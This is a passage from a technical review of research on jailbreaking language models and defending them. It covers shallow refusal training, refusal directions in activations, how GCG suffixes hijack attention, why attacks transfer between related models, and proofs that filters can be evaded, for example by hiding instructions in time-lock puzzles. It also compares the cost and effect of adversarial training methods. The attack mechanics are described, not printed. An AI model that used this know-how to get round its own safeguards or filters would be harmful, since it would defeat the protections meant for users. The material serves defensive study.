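| GCG, same 330 requests | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| GCG, requests from the AdvBench test set | 65.6 | 19.0 |

The new training nearly eliminated the attack it most resembled, with little loss of general quality. Some of the improvement may come from the extra safety training alone, since the comparison model received none. GCG still worked on almost a fifth of requests. The deepened model could usually recover from 40 tokens of harmful text, so the GCG suffixes were probably doing more than getting the model to start its answer compliantly.

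Two papers from 2026 also extend the effect of safety training further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary preference training with a staged version that presents the examples in a planned order. Averaged over three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens. Models trained in stages were also harder to jailbreak by supplying the start of an answer.

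*ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model assess a request and commit to a decision before it replies. The effect of training then peaks near the decision rather than at the first token. This may mostly move the weak point rather than remove it, because overwriting the decision made the rest of the reply safer or less safe to match the new decision.

The term "shallow" fits the model's behaviour better than its internal representations. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the special tokens that chat software uses to mark the start of the assistant's turn and inserted them partway through an answer. The model's internal activations at those tokens clearly separated harmful answers from harmless ones, and the separation grew as the answer got longer. The model continued harmful answers even though it still had the information it needed to refuse.

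### One direction for refusal, or several

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, identified the refusal direction that Ball and colleagues later used to study transfer. They found such a direction in each of 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and showed that it largely controls refusal. When they added the direction, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

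If refusal depends so heavily on one quantity, a prompt that lowers that quantity may be enough to prevent refusal. Arditi and colleagues tested this with a single optimised suffix on Qwen 1.8B. They measured the cosine similarity between the model's activations and the refusal direction, which is 1 when the two directions are identical, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Over 128 harmful requests, the similarity stayed high when a random suffix followed the request, but dropped to about the level of harmless requests with the optimised suffix. This explanation therefore gives a measurable difference between random and optimised gibberish, which mismatched generalisation does not.

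Ball and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 40,000 suffixes, and measured three factors: how strongly a request activates the direction, how far the suffix pushes against it, and the suffix's effect in other directions. Together these explained 69% of the variation in jailbreak success on Qwen 2.5, 59% on Llama 2 and 50% on Vicuna, but only 19% on Llama 3.2, which was also the hardest of the four to jailbreak.

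Pushing the activations away from refusal had a smaller effect than the correlations suggest. When the search also rewarded this push, the success rate on Llama 3.2 rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at best, and stronger rewards lowered it. The activations come from the end of the prompt, just before the answer, and whether the model refuses may be nearly determined by then. Some of the correlation could therefore arise because the activations reflect the outcome rather than cause it.

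Whether an attack succeeds can depend on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) created attacks on seven open models under a default system prompt, then reran them after replacing that prompt with one of five personality descriptions. The success rate of one attack on Llama-2-7B rose from 2% to 58%, while that of another on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 54% to 2%. Harmful requests without an attack failed under every prompt.

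In 18 of 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality raised the success rate. That count is weak evidence, because the best of five results would beat a single baseline in about 17 or 18 of 21 cases even if all six prompts were interchangeable. The size of the swings is much harder to put down to chance. Park and colleagues found that the position of the activations along a refusal-related direction strongly predicted which attacks worked. They suggest that safety training may not generalise evenly across contexts, so their result supports Wei and colleagues' account as well as the one based on a refusal direction.

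A personality description can work without cancelling refusal directly. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) extracts a direction for a compliant persona and compares it with the refusal direction. The cosine similarity was −0.18 in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model, far from the −1 of exact opposites.

Other work challenges the idea of a single refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal. The similarity between directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles. Steering a model along any of them nevertheless produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. The paper's explanation is that the different kinds of refusal share a core, and each also has its own features that affect the style of the refusal. Removing individual directions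 left other components of refusal in place. A single direction may therefore be enough to control refusal without accounting for all of it.

*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes two earlier findings that are consistent with this. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions, so a model can still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak suppresses the refusal. Like the result from *Any-Depth Alignment*, this places the failure between recognising harm and acting on it. Jailbreaks that hide the harm, for example with an encoding that the model only partly decodes, may need a different explanation.

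### How a suffix takes over

A suffix influences later tokens through attention, which passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. In the Qwen model, Arditi and colleagues identified the eight attention components that contributed most to the refusal direction. These components normally drew on the harmful request, but drew on the optimised suffix instead when it was added.

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) examined this mechanism on a larger scale in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. They made 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma-2-2B, each optimised on one request, and tried them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the best worked on 20% to 60%.

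The researchers then traced how the suffixes took effect. Chat software inserts a few formatting tokens between the user's text and the model's answer. Blocking attention from the suffix to these tokens made almost all of 1,000 successful jailbreaks fail. In a second test, the researchers copied the attention outputs at these tokens from a successful attack into a failed one on the same request. This alone turned most of the failures into successes.

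They also measured how far the suffix dominates the last formatting token. If Y is the total attention output there and Y_suffix is the part that comes from the suffix, the dominance score is

(Y_suffix · Y) / ‖Y‖²

The scores of all the tokens in the prompt add up to 1. GCG suffixes scored about 1.5 times as high as other kinds of suffix, including handwritten jailbreaks, and the harmful request contributed almost nothing in the later layers. Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.55 at the most informative layer. This correlation is moderate, so dominance explains only part of what makes a suffix universal.

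These results help explain the GCG attacks that deeper training did not stop. Ben-Tov and colleagues repeated the blocking test with a compliant opening already written for the model, so the suffix no longer had to produce one. For most suffixes, blocking still defeated more than 60% of the attacks. The suffix evidently weakens refusal beyond the first few words of the answer, even though it acts through a handful of tokens just before the answer begins.

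An experiment that weakened the strongest 1% of connections between the user's text and the formatting tokens supports the same conclusion. The change reduced the success of GCG prompts from 60% to 9% on Gemma-2-2B, 16% on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 24% on Llama-3.1-8B, while scores on two general tests fell by at most 2.2 percentage points. The suffixes came from searches against unmodified models, so the result is better evidence for the explanation than for weakening these connections as a defence. The handwritten prompts' lower scores suggest that readable jailbreaks may rely on something else.

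### Why related models share weaknesses

None of this explains why a prompt found on one model works on another. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and sampled ten answers from each model to each of the resulting 10,329 prompts.

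One study measured how similarly two models represent text by finding the 100 nearest neighbours of each of 10,000 harmless prompts in each model's activations, then calculating how much the two models' sets of neighbours overlapped. Jailbreaks never transferred weakly between highly similar models, but they also transferred strongly between some dissimilar ones. Similarity therefore seems to be sufficient for strong transfer but not necessary.

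The researchers then made models more alike by training one to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. Training Qwen-2.5 14B to imitate Gemma-2 27B raised the similarity between them from 0.28 to 0.42. In this pair and two others, jailbreaks that worked on the imitating model then transferred better to the model it imitated, even though the training included none of that model's harmful answers. This fits the 2023 finding that suffixes found using Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT's answers, worked well against OpenAI's models.

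Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in models' representations, not merely a failure of safety training to generalise. Their experiments show that shared representations play a role, but they don't separate the two causes. If two models represent text in similar ways and learn to refuse from similar examples, their refusals are likely to fail in similar places.

### What theory rules out

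The experiments leave open whether better training could remove every jailbreak. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that under certain assumptions it could not, unless it removed the unwanted behaviour completely. They treat a model's distribution over text as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊

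Here α is the weight of the bad part before anyone has entered a prompt. Safety training may make it tiny. A prompt s then changes the odds in favour of the bad part to

[α / (1 − α)] × [P₋(s) / P₊(s)]

Suppose the prompt consists of text typical of P₋, and each sentence raises the logarithm of the second ratio by at least β on average. After n sentences, the odds are roughly α × e^(βn). They pass 1 when n reaches ln(1/α)/β. If α is one in a billion and β is 7, this takes three sentences. If training makes the bad part another billion times rarer, it takes six sentences.

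The full theorem uses a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). It assumes that P₋ has an average score no higher than some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. There is then a prompt of

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, for any ε above zero. A fixed set of good instructions at the start lengthens the required prompt roughly in proportion to its own length. Drawing n answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds only ln(n)/β sentences, which is less than one for 100 answers when β is 7.

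Wolf and colleagues found that a prompt of about three sentences was enough to reverse Llama-2-13B-Chat's behaviour on agreeableness, in line with the estimated ln(1/α)/β. They could not extract the bad part of the model, so they used a second copy, fine-tuned to behave badly, as a stand-in. They also found that β was about five times as large for the safety-trained model as for the base model. They conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to pick out with a prompt.

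The proof's weakest assumption is that a real model contains a part that behaves badly whatever the prompt. Harmful knowledge might instead be available only in particular contexts. The proof also builds its prompt from samples of the bad behaviour. Disagreeable remarks are easy to find, but an attacker seeking expert technical help may have no samples of it, because that help is what the attacker is trying to get.

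Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some possible models, a developer cannot make up for the model's weaknesses by putting a filter in front of it. Their proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are messages that anyone can lock quickly but nobody can open without a set amount of computation. An attacker locks a harmful instruction in such a puzzle and encodes the puzzle in the word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt. The model decodes the puzzle, spends the computation to open it and follows the instruction. A filter that runs much faster than the model cannot open the puzzle or tell the prompt from an innocent one.

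A second theorem covers filters on the model's answers. Its proof constructs models whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from safe ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. Here the harm itself must be hard to recognise, as in a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers.

These theorems prove that such models exist, but Ball, Gluch and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their main result may behave in a contrived way. There is no evidence that commercial chatbots solve time-lock puzzles hidden in their prompts. The first theorem also doesn't apply to a filter that uses about as much computation as the model, or to one that reads the model's internal activations. Ball, Gluch and colleagues conclude more broadly that external filters cannot make a model safe, which seems to conflict with Angell and colleagues' recommendation to rely more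 on external classifiers. The two positions are compatible if the aim is to stop most attacks rather than every conceivable one, and experiments are needed to measure how well deployed filters perform.

Neither theory shows how much work a jailbreak takes in practice. Wolf and colleagues' bound is on the number of sentences in a prompt, not the work of finding them, and the filtering theorems assume that the model can already decode the attacker's message. A defence could make every successful attack take a thousand times as much work without contradicting either theory.

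## Why is it expensive to train a model against concrete prompts?

Adversarial training is the most direct way to make jailbreaks harder to find. It takes little compute for images, where one gradient is enough to produce an attack, but optimising a single suffix can take hundreds of thousands of passes through a language model.

### The training objective

Adversarial training is a min-max problem. For each harmful request x, an attacker chooses the worst prompt x′ from a permitted set N(x). The developer then chooses the model parameters θ that give the lowest average loss on those worst prompts:

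min over θ of average over x of [ max over x′ in N(x) of loss(θ, x′) ]

The choice of N(x) again determines whether the attack uses suffixes, rewordings or shifted embeddings.

In image classification, the attacker maximises the same loss that the developer minimises. Training against jailbreaks departs from this a little. The attacker looks for the prompt x* that makes one particular harmful answer ŷ most likely, and the developer minimises a loss with three terms. In the version that Mazeika and colleagues introduced, the loss is

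−log(1 − P(ŷ | x*)) − log P(refusal | x*) − log P(y | x)

where the x and y in the last term are a harmless request and a good answer to it.

The first term, the away loss, penalises the model for making the harmful answer likely. It is 2.3 when P(ŷ | x*) is 0.9 and 0.01 when that probability is 0.01. The model could still give a different harmful answer, so the second term, the toward loss, trains it to produce a fixed refusal. The third term, the utility loss, is ordinary training on harmless conversations. Without it, the model can do very well on the other two terms by refusing everything.

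These terms are hard to balance. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) replaced the away loss with log P(ŷ | x*) because the original form gave a much worse trade-off between safety and usefulness. The new term has no lower limit, so the model can keep reducing it by making an already unlikely answer even less likely. In early experiments this term dominated the training, and the models stopped answering harmless requests. The researchers therefore added a cut-off beyond which further reductions in the term barely lower the loss.

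A utility term also preserves helpfulness only on the kinds of request in its data. Xhonneux and colleagues found that Mazeika and colleagues' model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?". The harmful training requests were mostly commands, and the model had apparently learned to refuse commands as well as harmful requests.

### A search inside every update

Finding x* is the expensive part. A training pass over L tokens takes about 6NL operations on a model with N parameters: 2NL for the forward pass and 4NL for the backward pass. A standard GCG search makes 256,000 forward passes at 2NL each, so over the same 100 tokens

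(256,000 × 2NL) / 6NL ≈ 85,000

Finding each training example with a full search would take about 85,000 times as much computation as training the model on it.

Running all the searches once before training and reusing the suffixes would use less compute. But every update changes the model, so a suffix optimised against the old weights may no longer be the worst case for the new ones. The method in *MIXAT* lost much of its robustness when all the attacks were made in advance on the starting model.

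Readable prompts don't need a GCG search, but Fu and Wang (2026) point out in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* that people or AI agents must write them. This takes little work against a weak model such as Vicuna, but it takes more as the model improves, because more of the attempts fail. Concrete prompts are therefore expensive because someone has to keep optimising them against a model that is getting better at refusing, rather than because they consist of text.

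### How R2D2 reuses its suffixes

Mazeika and colleagues made training on GCG suffixes feasible with a method called Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense, or R2D2. It borrows an idea from fast adversarial training on images, which is to keep old attacks and improve them instead of starting again. They applied it to the base version of Mistral 7B as follows:

1. Set up a pool of 180 test cases, each with a prompt and a target answer.
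2. Draw eight cases at random and improve each one with five GCG steps against the current model.
3. Compute the away and toward losses on these eight cases and the utility loss on ordinary conversations, then update the model to reduce the total.
4. Repeat from step 2. After every 50 updates, reset a random 20% of the pool so that the suffixes stay varied.

The run ended after 500 updates. The pool of earlier suffixes helps because each update changes the model only slightly, so a suffix from a few updates ago is a far better starting point than a meaningless string.

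With these settings, the whole run makes 500 × 8 × 5 = 20,000 GCG steps, the same number as 40 standard searches. Mazeika and colleagues give 20 minutes as the time for one search on a 7-billion-parameter model using an A100, so 40 searches would take about 13 hours. A separate search for each of the 4,000 examples would take more than 1,300 hours.

This saving weakens the attack. Each place in the pool is selected about 22 times during the run, so it receives about 110 GCG steps, less than a quarter of a standard search. Resets also discard some of that progress. Even so, the trained model resisted GCG better than any other model in the comparison.

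Estimates of how much more computation R2D2 needs than continuous training vary widely. Xhonneux and colleagues counted 165.6 million forward and backward passes for R2D2 and 234,000 for their own continuous method, CAT, a ratio of about 708. (The paper's figure of 299 times is for a second method, which makes more passes than CAT.) But they assumed 2,000 updates with 32 suffixes each, taking the batch size from R2D2's public code. The settings printed in Mazeika and colleagues' paper give about 10 million passes, or 44 times as many as CAT.

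The true number of passes probably lies between the two counts, though the timings don't settle the question. Xhonneux and colleagues measured 1,568 seconds on one A100 for a single R2D2 update, against 3.2 seconds for CAT. At 1,568 seconds each, 2,000 updates would take about 870 hours on one A100. Mazeika and colleagues report 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours in total, which is far less than 870 but far more than the 13 hours of searching implied by the printed settings.

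### What the training runs cost

*MIXAT* gives the most useful cost comparison because it prices the rented computer time for several methods. The table shows its figures for Zephyr-7B, a chat model built on Mistral 7B. The R2D2 row uses the time Mazeika and colleagues reported. GPU-hours are the number of processors multiplied by the running time, and an H200 is a newer, faster processor than an A100.

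| Training method | Processors | Time | GPU-hours | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 (GCG suffixes) | 8 A100 | 16h00 | 128 | $192.0 |
| CAT (shifted embeddings) | 2 A100 | 6h40 | 13.3 | $20.0 |
| Reworded requests only | 2 A100 | 2h50 | 5.7 | $8.9 |
| Mixed (rewordings and shifted embeddings) | 2 A100 | 4h00 | 8 | $11.2 |
| Latent (shifted hidden states) | 1 H200 | 1h40 | 1.7 | $8.3 |
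| Mixed | 1 H200 | 2h05 | 2.1 | $10.6 |
| Mixed, with 10% GCG suffixes | 1 H200 | 16h00 | 16 | $80.2 |

R2D2 cost about 17 times as much as the mixed method and about ten times as much as CAT. GCG accounts for only part of the difference. R2D2 also trained a base model to hold a conversation, so some of the $192 paid for ordinary training.

The last two rows are more directly comparable because they use the same model, processor and number of updates. Replacing a tenth of the training examples with GCG suffixes raised the training time from 125 minutes to 960, a factor of 7.7. The paper's text gives the increase as five times in one place and eight times in another, and its table supports eight. The searches took about 87% of the training time, even though they ran for only 100 steps, a fifth of the usual number.

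The increase was similar for other models. Training time for Llama-3-8B rose from 1h40 to 12h50, again a factor of 7.7. For Qwen2.5-14B, trained on two H200s, it rose from 3h00 to 24h15, a factor of 8.1. A larger model slows the search and the rest of the training by about the same proportion.

Testing a trained model can take more compute than training it. *MIXAT* estimates that running GCG on 240 HarmBench requests would take six days on one A100 for each model. That is 144 GPU-hours, 18 times as many as the mixed training took. The paper therefore tested GCG on 40 requests, as Xhonneux and colleagues had done. The compute needed for concrete attacks limits both how much an academic group can train and how well it can tell whether the training worked.

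### Training on shorter suffixes

One way to save computation is to train on shorter suffixes. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model trained this way can learn to resist much longer ones.

Their proof concerns a simplified model, a single-layer linear transformer that learns from examples in its prompt. The prompt contains N pairs of inputs and outputs related by a hidden linear rule, and the model has to predict the output for a new input with d components. An attacker appends M further pairs and shifts each of their inputs by up to a fixed distance, which stands in for an adversarial suffix of M tokens. If the model trains against M_train altered pairs and later faces M_test of them, its error is at most of the order

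d + d²/N + N² × M_test² / M_train⁴

Only the last term of the bound depends on the suffix lengths, so training on longer suffixes does not reduce the first two. If the attacker's suffix becomes four times as long, M_test² grows 16-fold, and doubling the training length cancels the increase because M_train⁴ also grows 16-fold. The training length therefore needs to grow only with the square root of the attack length. The bound leaves out the constants, so it does not show that training on ten-token suffixes protects against a 100-token suffix.

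Fu and colleagues checked the pattern by training five chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters against GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacking them with suffixes of up to 120 tokens. On all five models, the success rate of GCG attacks rose with √M_test / M_train, where M_test is the length of the attack suffix and M_train is the length of the training suffix, with correlations above 0.7. Training on 20-token suffixes lowered the success rate of suffix attacks by at least 30% in every setting, even when the attack used 120 tokens. For some attacks that the models had not trained on, there was no correlation, in some cases because training had already brought the success rate close to zero.

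The savings are real but modest:

| Model | 5 tokens | 20 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 10.2 h | 13.8 h | 20.4 h |
| Mistral-7B | 8.9 h | 12.0 h | 19.0 h |
| Llama-2-7B | 9.9 h | 13.2 h | 20.0 h |
| Llama-3-8B | 9.7 h | 13.1 h | 20.2 h |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.1 h | 11.7 h | 18.4 h |

Shortening the suffix from 50 tokens to 20 cuts training time by about a third, and shortening it to 5 only halves the time. This is probably because every pass still has to process the request and the target answer. A shorter suffix makes each pass faster, but training still has to search for the suffix.

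### Searching on a smaller copy

Another option is to run the search on a model that needs less computation. He, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* with latent adversarial training, which shifts a model's hidden states instead of searching over tokens. They estimate that even without that search, the eight steps of the inner attack account for about two-thirds of the computation.

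They removed a quarter of the neurons from the model's MLP blocks (the parts of each layer that process every token separately), computed the attack on this smaller copy and applied it to the full model. They kept the neurons with the largest product of activation and gradient, meaning those that were both active and influential on the loss. After Pythia-1.4B was trained this way, GCG succeeded 33% of the time, against 26% when the training attacks were computed on the full model. GCG's success rate was 95% when they removed a random quarter of the neurons instead, and 89% when they removed half using the activation-gradient rule, so training on attacks from too crude a copy evidently gives the full model very little protection.

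He and colleagues also froze the model and trained only a small correction to its hidden states. The table shows the computation per training step in teraFLOPs, followed by GCG's success rate against the trained models. These models classified film reviews as positive or not, so a success means a wrong label rather than a harmful answer.

| Model | R2D2 | Latent training | Latent with both savings | GCG success, latent | GCG success, both savings |
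|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 161.7 | 28.6 | 19.6 | 14% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 331.2 | 66.4 | 39.2 | 10% | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,750.4 | 167.0 | 139.8 | 2% | 15% |

The average compute saving over ordinary latent training is 29.6%, but on the largest model it is only 16%, and GCG succeeds there more than seven times as often. Peak memory fell by more than half, which may matter more than the FLOPs to a group with few processors. R2D2's compute rises 11-fold between the second and third models, while that of latent training rises 2.5-fold. The R2D2 settings therefore probably differed between those models, so the last row is a poor guide to how R2D2's compute grows with model size.

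### Does the attacker or the defender gain from more compute?

Whether adversarial training is worth the compute depends on how much more compute an attacker then needs. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) measured this on two model families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, ranging from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Most of the tests were classification tasks such as spotting spam, which even very small models can do well, so that models of different sizes could be compared fairly. Each round of adversarial training used 1,000 examples.

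Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation overall, because each example took more computation to process. The attacker's success rate rose smoothly with the computation used for the attack, whether or not the model had been adversarially trained.

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues plotted the compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against the compute the defender has spent on training, with both axes logarithmic. A straight line with slope s on such a plot means that

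attack compute ∝ (defence compute)^s

If the slope s is 1, doubling the defence budget forces the attacker to double theirs. The measured slopes were below 1 for every model size. With a slope of 0.5, for instance, a defender who spent 100 times as much would force the attacker to spend only 10 times as much.

However, the curves for larger models were higher, so a given amount of defensive training protected them more. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model could eventually take more compute than defending it. This extrapolates from classifiers far smaller than today's frontier models, so it is better treated as a hypothesis than a forecast.

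Training can still be worthwhile when the slope is below 1. A developer spends compute on training once per model, whereas an attacker without a universal suffix, as in these experiments, spends compute on every request separately. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that defenders should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers, not impossible. Training with a slope below 1 can meet that aim if the attacker's budget is small.

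How much extra safety training helps also depends on the attack. In Ehghaghi and colleagues' results, it increased the compute needed to break Qwen3-4B with PAIR but reduced the compute needed with GCG. An exchange rate between defence and attack compute therefore applies only to a particular attack and kind of training.

### Is expense the real obstacle?

All the costs so far are trivial for a company that trains frontier models. None of these papers reports what such a company spends on adversarial training, so any estimate has to be extrapolated. *MIXAT* found that costs grew roughly in line with model size. On that basis, the $192 R2D2 run would cost about $27,000 on a model with a trillion parameters. Even a full GCG search for each of R2D2's 4,000 examples, at the same $1.50 per A100-hour, would cost less than $300,000.

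Other factors multiply that figure:

- **Context length.** The cost of a pass grows at least in proportion to the number of tokens, so prompts of 10,000 tokens instead of 100 would turn $27,000 into about $2.7 million. Reusing the computation for the unchanged part of a prompt would save some of this.
- **Range of harms.** R2D2's pool held 180 cases. Covering ten times as many, with the same effort on each, would multiply the cost by ten again.
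- **New models.** Suffixes tuned to one model are not the worst case for its successor, so the developer has to repeat the work with each release.

Together, the first two bring the cost to about $27 million per model, which is substantial but not prohibitive for a frontier developer. The waiting time may be a bigger problem. Each GCG step depends on the result of the last, so extra processors can speed up a step but cannot run 500 steps at once, and the training update has to wait for them to finish.

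Incomplete coverage of attacks looks like the more serious obstacle, because training longer against one attack adds little protection against others. Mazeika and colleagues found that R2D2 helped less against PAIR and TAP than against GCG, and suggested that training may need several diverse attacks. When Fu and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B with 5-token suffixes, training took 10.2 hours and reduced PAIR's success rate from 84% to 53%. Training with 50-token suffixes took twice as long, and PAIR still succeeded on 55% of requests.

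If searching for attack prompts took less compute, a developer could train a model against more kinds of attack. But the developer could still include only the attacks it knows about, and an attacker can invent a new one after training ends.

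## Do cheaper forms of adversarial training protect against real prompts?

Searching for adversarial text is slow, so several groups instead train models against attacks that change the numbers inside the model. Users can't type these attacks, but the training still carries over to real prompts. How well it carries over depends heavily on which prompts the researchers test.

### Ten steps inside a small ball

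CAT, the continuous method of Xhonneux and colleagues, adds a shift δ to each token's embedding. The shift can point in any direction, but its length is at most ε, which is 5% to 10% of the average length of a token's embedding, depending on the model.

The search computes the gradient of the log probability of a harmful answer ŷ and moves every number in the shift by a fixed amount a, up or down according to the gradient's sign:

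δ ← δ + a × sign(∇ log P(ŷ | x + δ))

If a step moves a shift outside the ball, the program shortens the shift to length ε. With ε = 0.05, for example, a shift of (0.04, 0.04) has length 0.057 and becomes (0.035, 0.035). This shortening is the projection in "projected gradient descent", the usual name for the procedure. After ten steps, the developer trains the model to refuse the shifted request.

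The search over embeddings takes little compute because embeddings can take any value, so it can calculate each shift directly from the gradient instead of testing candidate token swaps. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, so ten steps use about as much compute as ten training passes. A full GCG search uses as much as about 85,000 training passes, or 8,500 times as much.

Xhonneux and colleagues trained five open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, then attacked them with text prompts from GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, which uses a genetic algorithm to write readable prompts. Average robustness rose considerably on every model, although PAIR still often succeeded against Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B. Gemma became no more robust when given the same kind of training without the embedding shifts, so the shifts mattered, at least on that model.

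They also report a correlation of 0.99 between how well versions of Gemma resisted continuous attacks and how well they resisted GCG. The reported p-value of 0.0075 matches a correlation this high from only four data points, so the result is weak evidence for using one kind of robustness as a proxy for the other.

### Shifting hidden states instead

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, applied the shift deeper in the network, to the hidden states that one of its layers computes. They reasoned that a model represents concepts more compactly there than in its input, so a small shift might cause a failure even if nobody has found an input that does. Real inputs cannot produce every hidden state, which Casper and colleagues see as an advantage because the training can then cover failures that the developer has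 not discovered. However, some of the training may target states that no prompt can produce.

Their attack was untargeted, meaning it made the right answer less likely without aiming at any particular wrong one. On images, latent training improved the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness to new attacks 68% more than training on altered inputs did. On a text classifier facing human-written adversarial examples, the advantage over training on shifted embeddings was only 1.1%. In some configurations, both kinds of training made a language model more responsive to a backdoor the researchers had planted.

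Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, made the attack targeted. To make a specific harmful answer likely, the attack shifts the hidden states of the prompt's tokens at four layers, with a separate limit on the size of the shift at each layer. The table gives attack success rates (in per cent) on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The last row combines embedding and latent attacks.

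| Training | PAIR | Start of answer supplied | GCG | Many examples plus GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 8.9 | 48.8 | 19.7 | 16.5 |
| Refusal training without attacks | 14.3 | 13.5 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| Refusal training with both attacks | 3.3 | 6.8 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

Most of the improvement against GCG came from refusal training alone. Against PAIR, refusal training helped only when it included attacks. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their judge may have overstated every success rate, since in some cases most of the "successes" they read by hand looked like false positives. But they still found jailbreaks for the final model by hand, though this was harder than usual. All their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

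### Why a shifted embedding may not stand in for text

The ball is small compared with the distance between words. Suppose every embedding has length 1 and unrelated tokens point in roughly perpendicular directions. Replacing one token with an unrelated one then moves the embedding by about √2 ≈ 1.41, 28 times an ε of 0.05. Even if all 20 tokens of a request move by the full ε, the combined distance is only √20 × 0.05, or about 0.22. Rewording a request also changes which tokens appear where, and a suffix adds new ones. Almost no real attack lies inside the ball, so continuous training can protect against text attacks only if the model generalises well beyond its training examples.

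Fu and Wang offer a theory, published in April 2026, of why it might. They take the linear transformer from the earlier proof about short suffixes, which predicts an output from N example pairs in its prompt, and add an embedding matrix W. During training, the attacker shifts the embeddings by up to ε. During testing, the attacker instead shifts the raw inputs of the last M pairs by up to ρ. The error is then at most of the order

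(1 + Mρ²/N²) × Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + a constant

The σᵢ are the singular values of W, which measure how much W stretches its input in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. Raising ε lowers the first term, so training on shifted embeddings lowers the bound for shifted inputs.

The proof still assumes continuous inputs that the attacker can move only a limited distance, so it leaves open whether the training protects against replacing a word or rewriting a request. The bound can also fall because the model becomes less useful. In the paper's formula for the trained model, if W stays fixed, every prediction shrinks towards zero as ε grows, whatever the prompt contains. A model that always predicts zero is robust but useless, as is a chatbot that refuses every request.

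Fu and Wang's experiments on real chat models had similar results. They used 100 harmful requests and attacked each five times. The quality score, corrected for length, is the share of comparisons in which a judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model. Figures are percentages before and after CAT.

| Model | GCG success | PAIR success | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6 → 12.6 | 64.4 → 7.8 | 76.9 → 36.7 |
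| Mistral-7B | 74.6 → 7.4 | 56.0 → 12.2 | 91.0 → 15.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0 → 23.6 | 24.2 → 13.4 | 86.7 → 67.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2 → 3.4 | 41.8 → 5.0 | 86.0 → 45.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2 → 20.6 | 46.2 → 15.2 | 91.1 → 77.1 |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8 → 18.0 | 21.0 → 4.4 | 64.0 → 41.8 |

Continuous training clearly does carry over to real text, but Mistral-7B became more robust while losing most of its quality.

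Guided by the bound, Fu and Wang added a penalty that pushes the singular values of the embedding matrix closer together. Quality rose to 65.1% on Vicuna and 29.1% on Mistral, though attack success rates also mostly rose by a few points. On Llama-3.1, quality fell to 29.7%. I would not credit the penalty with the improvements, because the new version also cut the weight of the adversarial loss to a fifth of its former value.

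 Changing the penalty's own weight between 0.2 and 1.0 also had no consistent effect.

### Moving the ball to a reworded request

MixAT, the method that *MIXAT* introduced in May 2025, keeps the ball small but changes its centre. A language model first rewrites the harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, picked at random. The ten-step attack then shifts the embeddings of the rewritten request. In symbols, the permitted set is

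{x′ + δ : x′ is a rewording of x, and each shift in δ has length at most ε}

The rewording moves a request farther than a shift can, and the gradient steps then search nearby for the worst point. By default, half the training batches start from reworded requests and half from plain ones.

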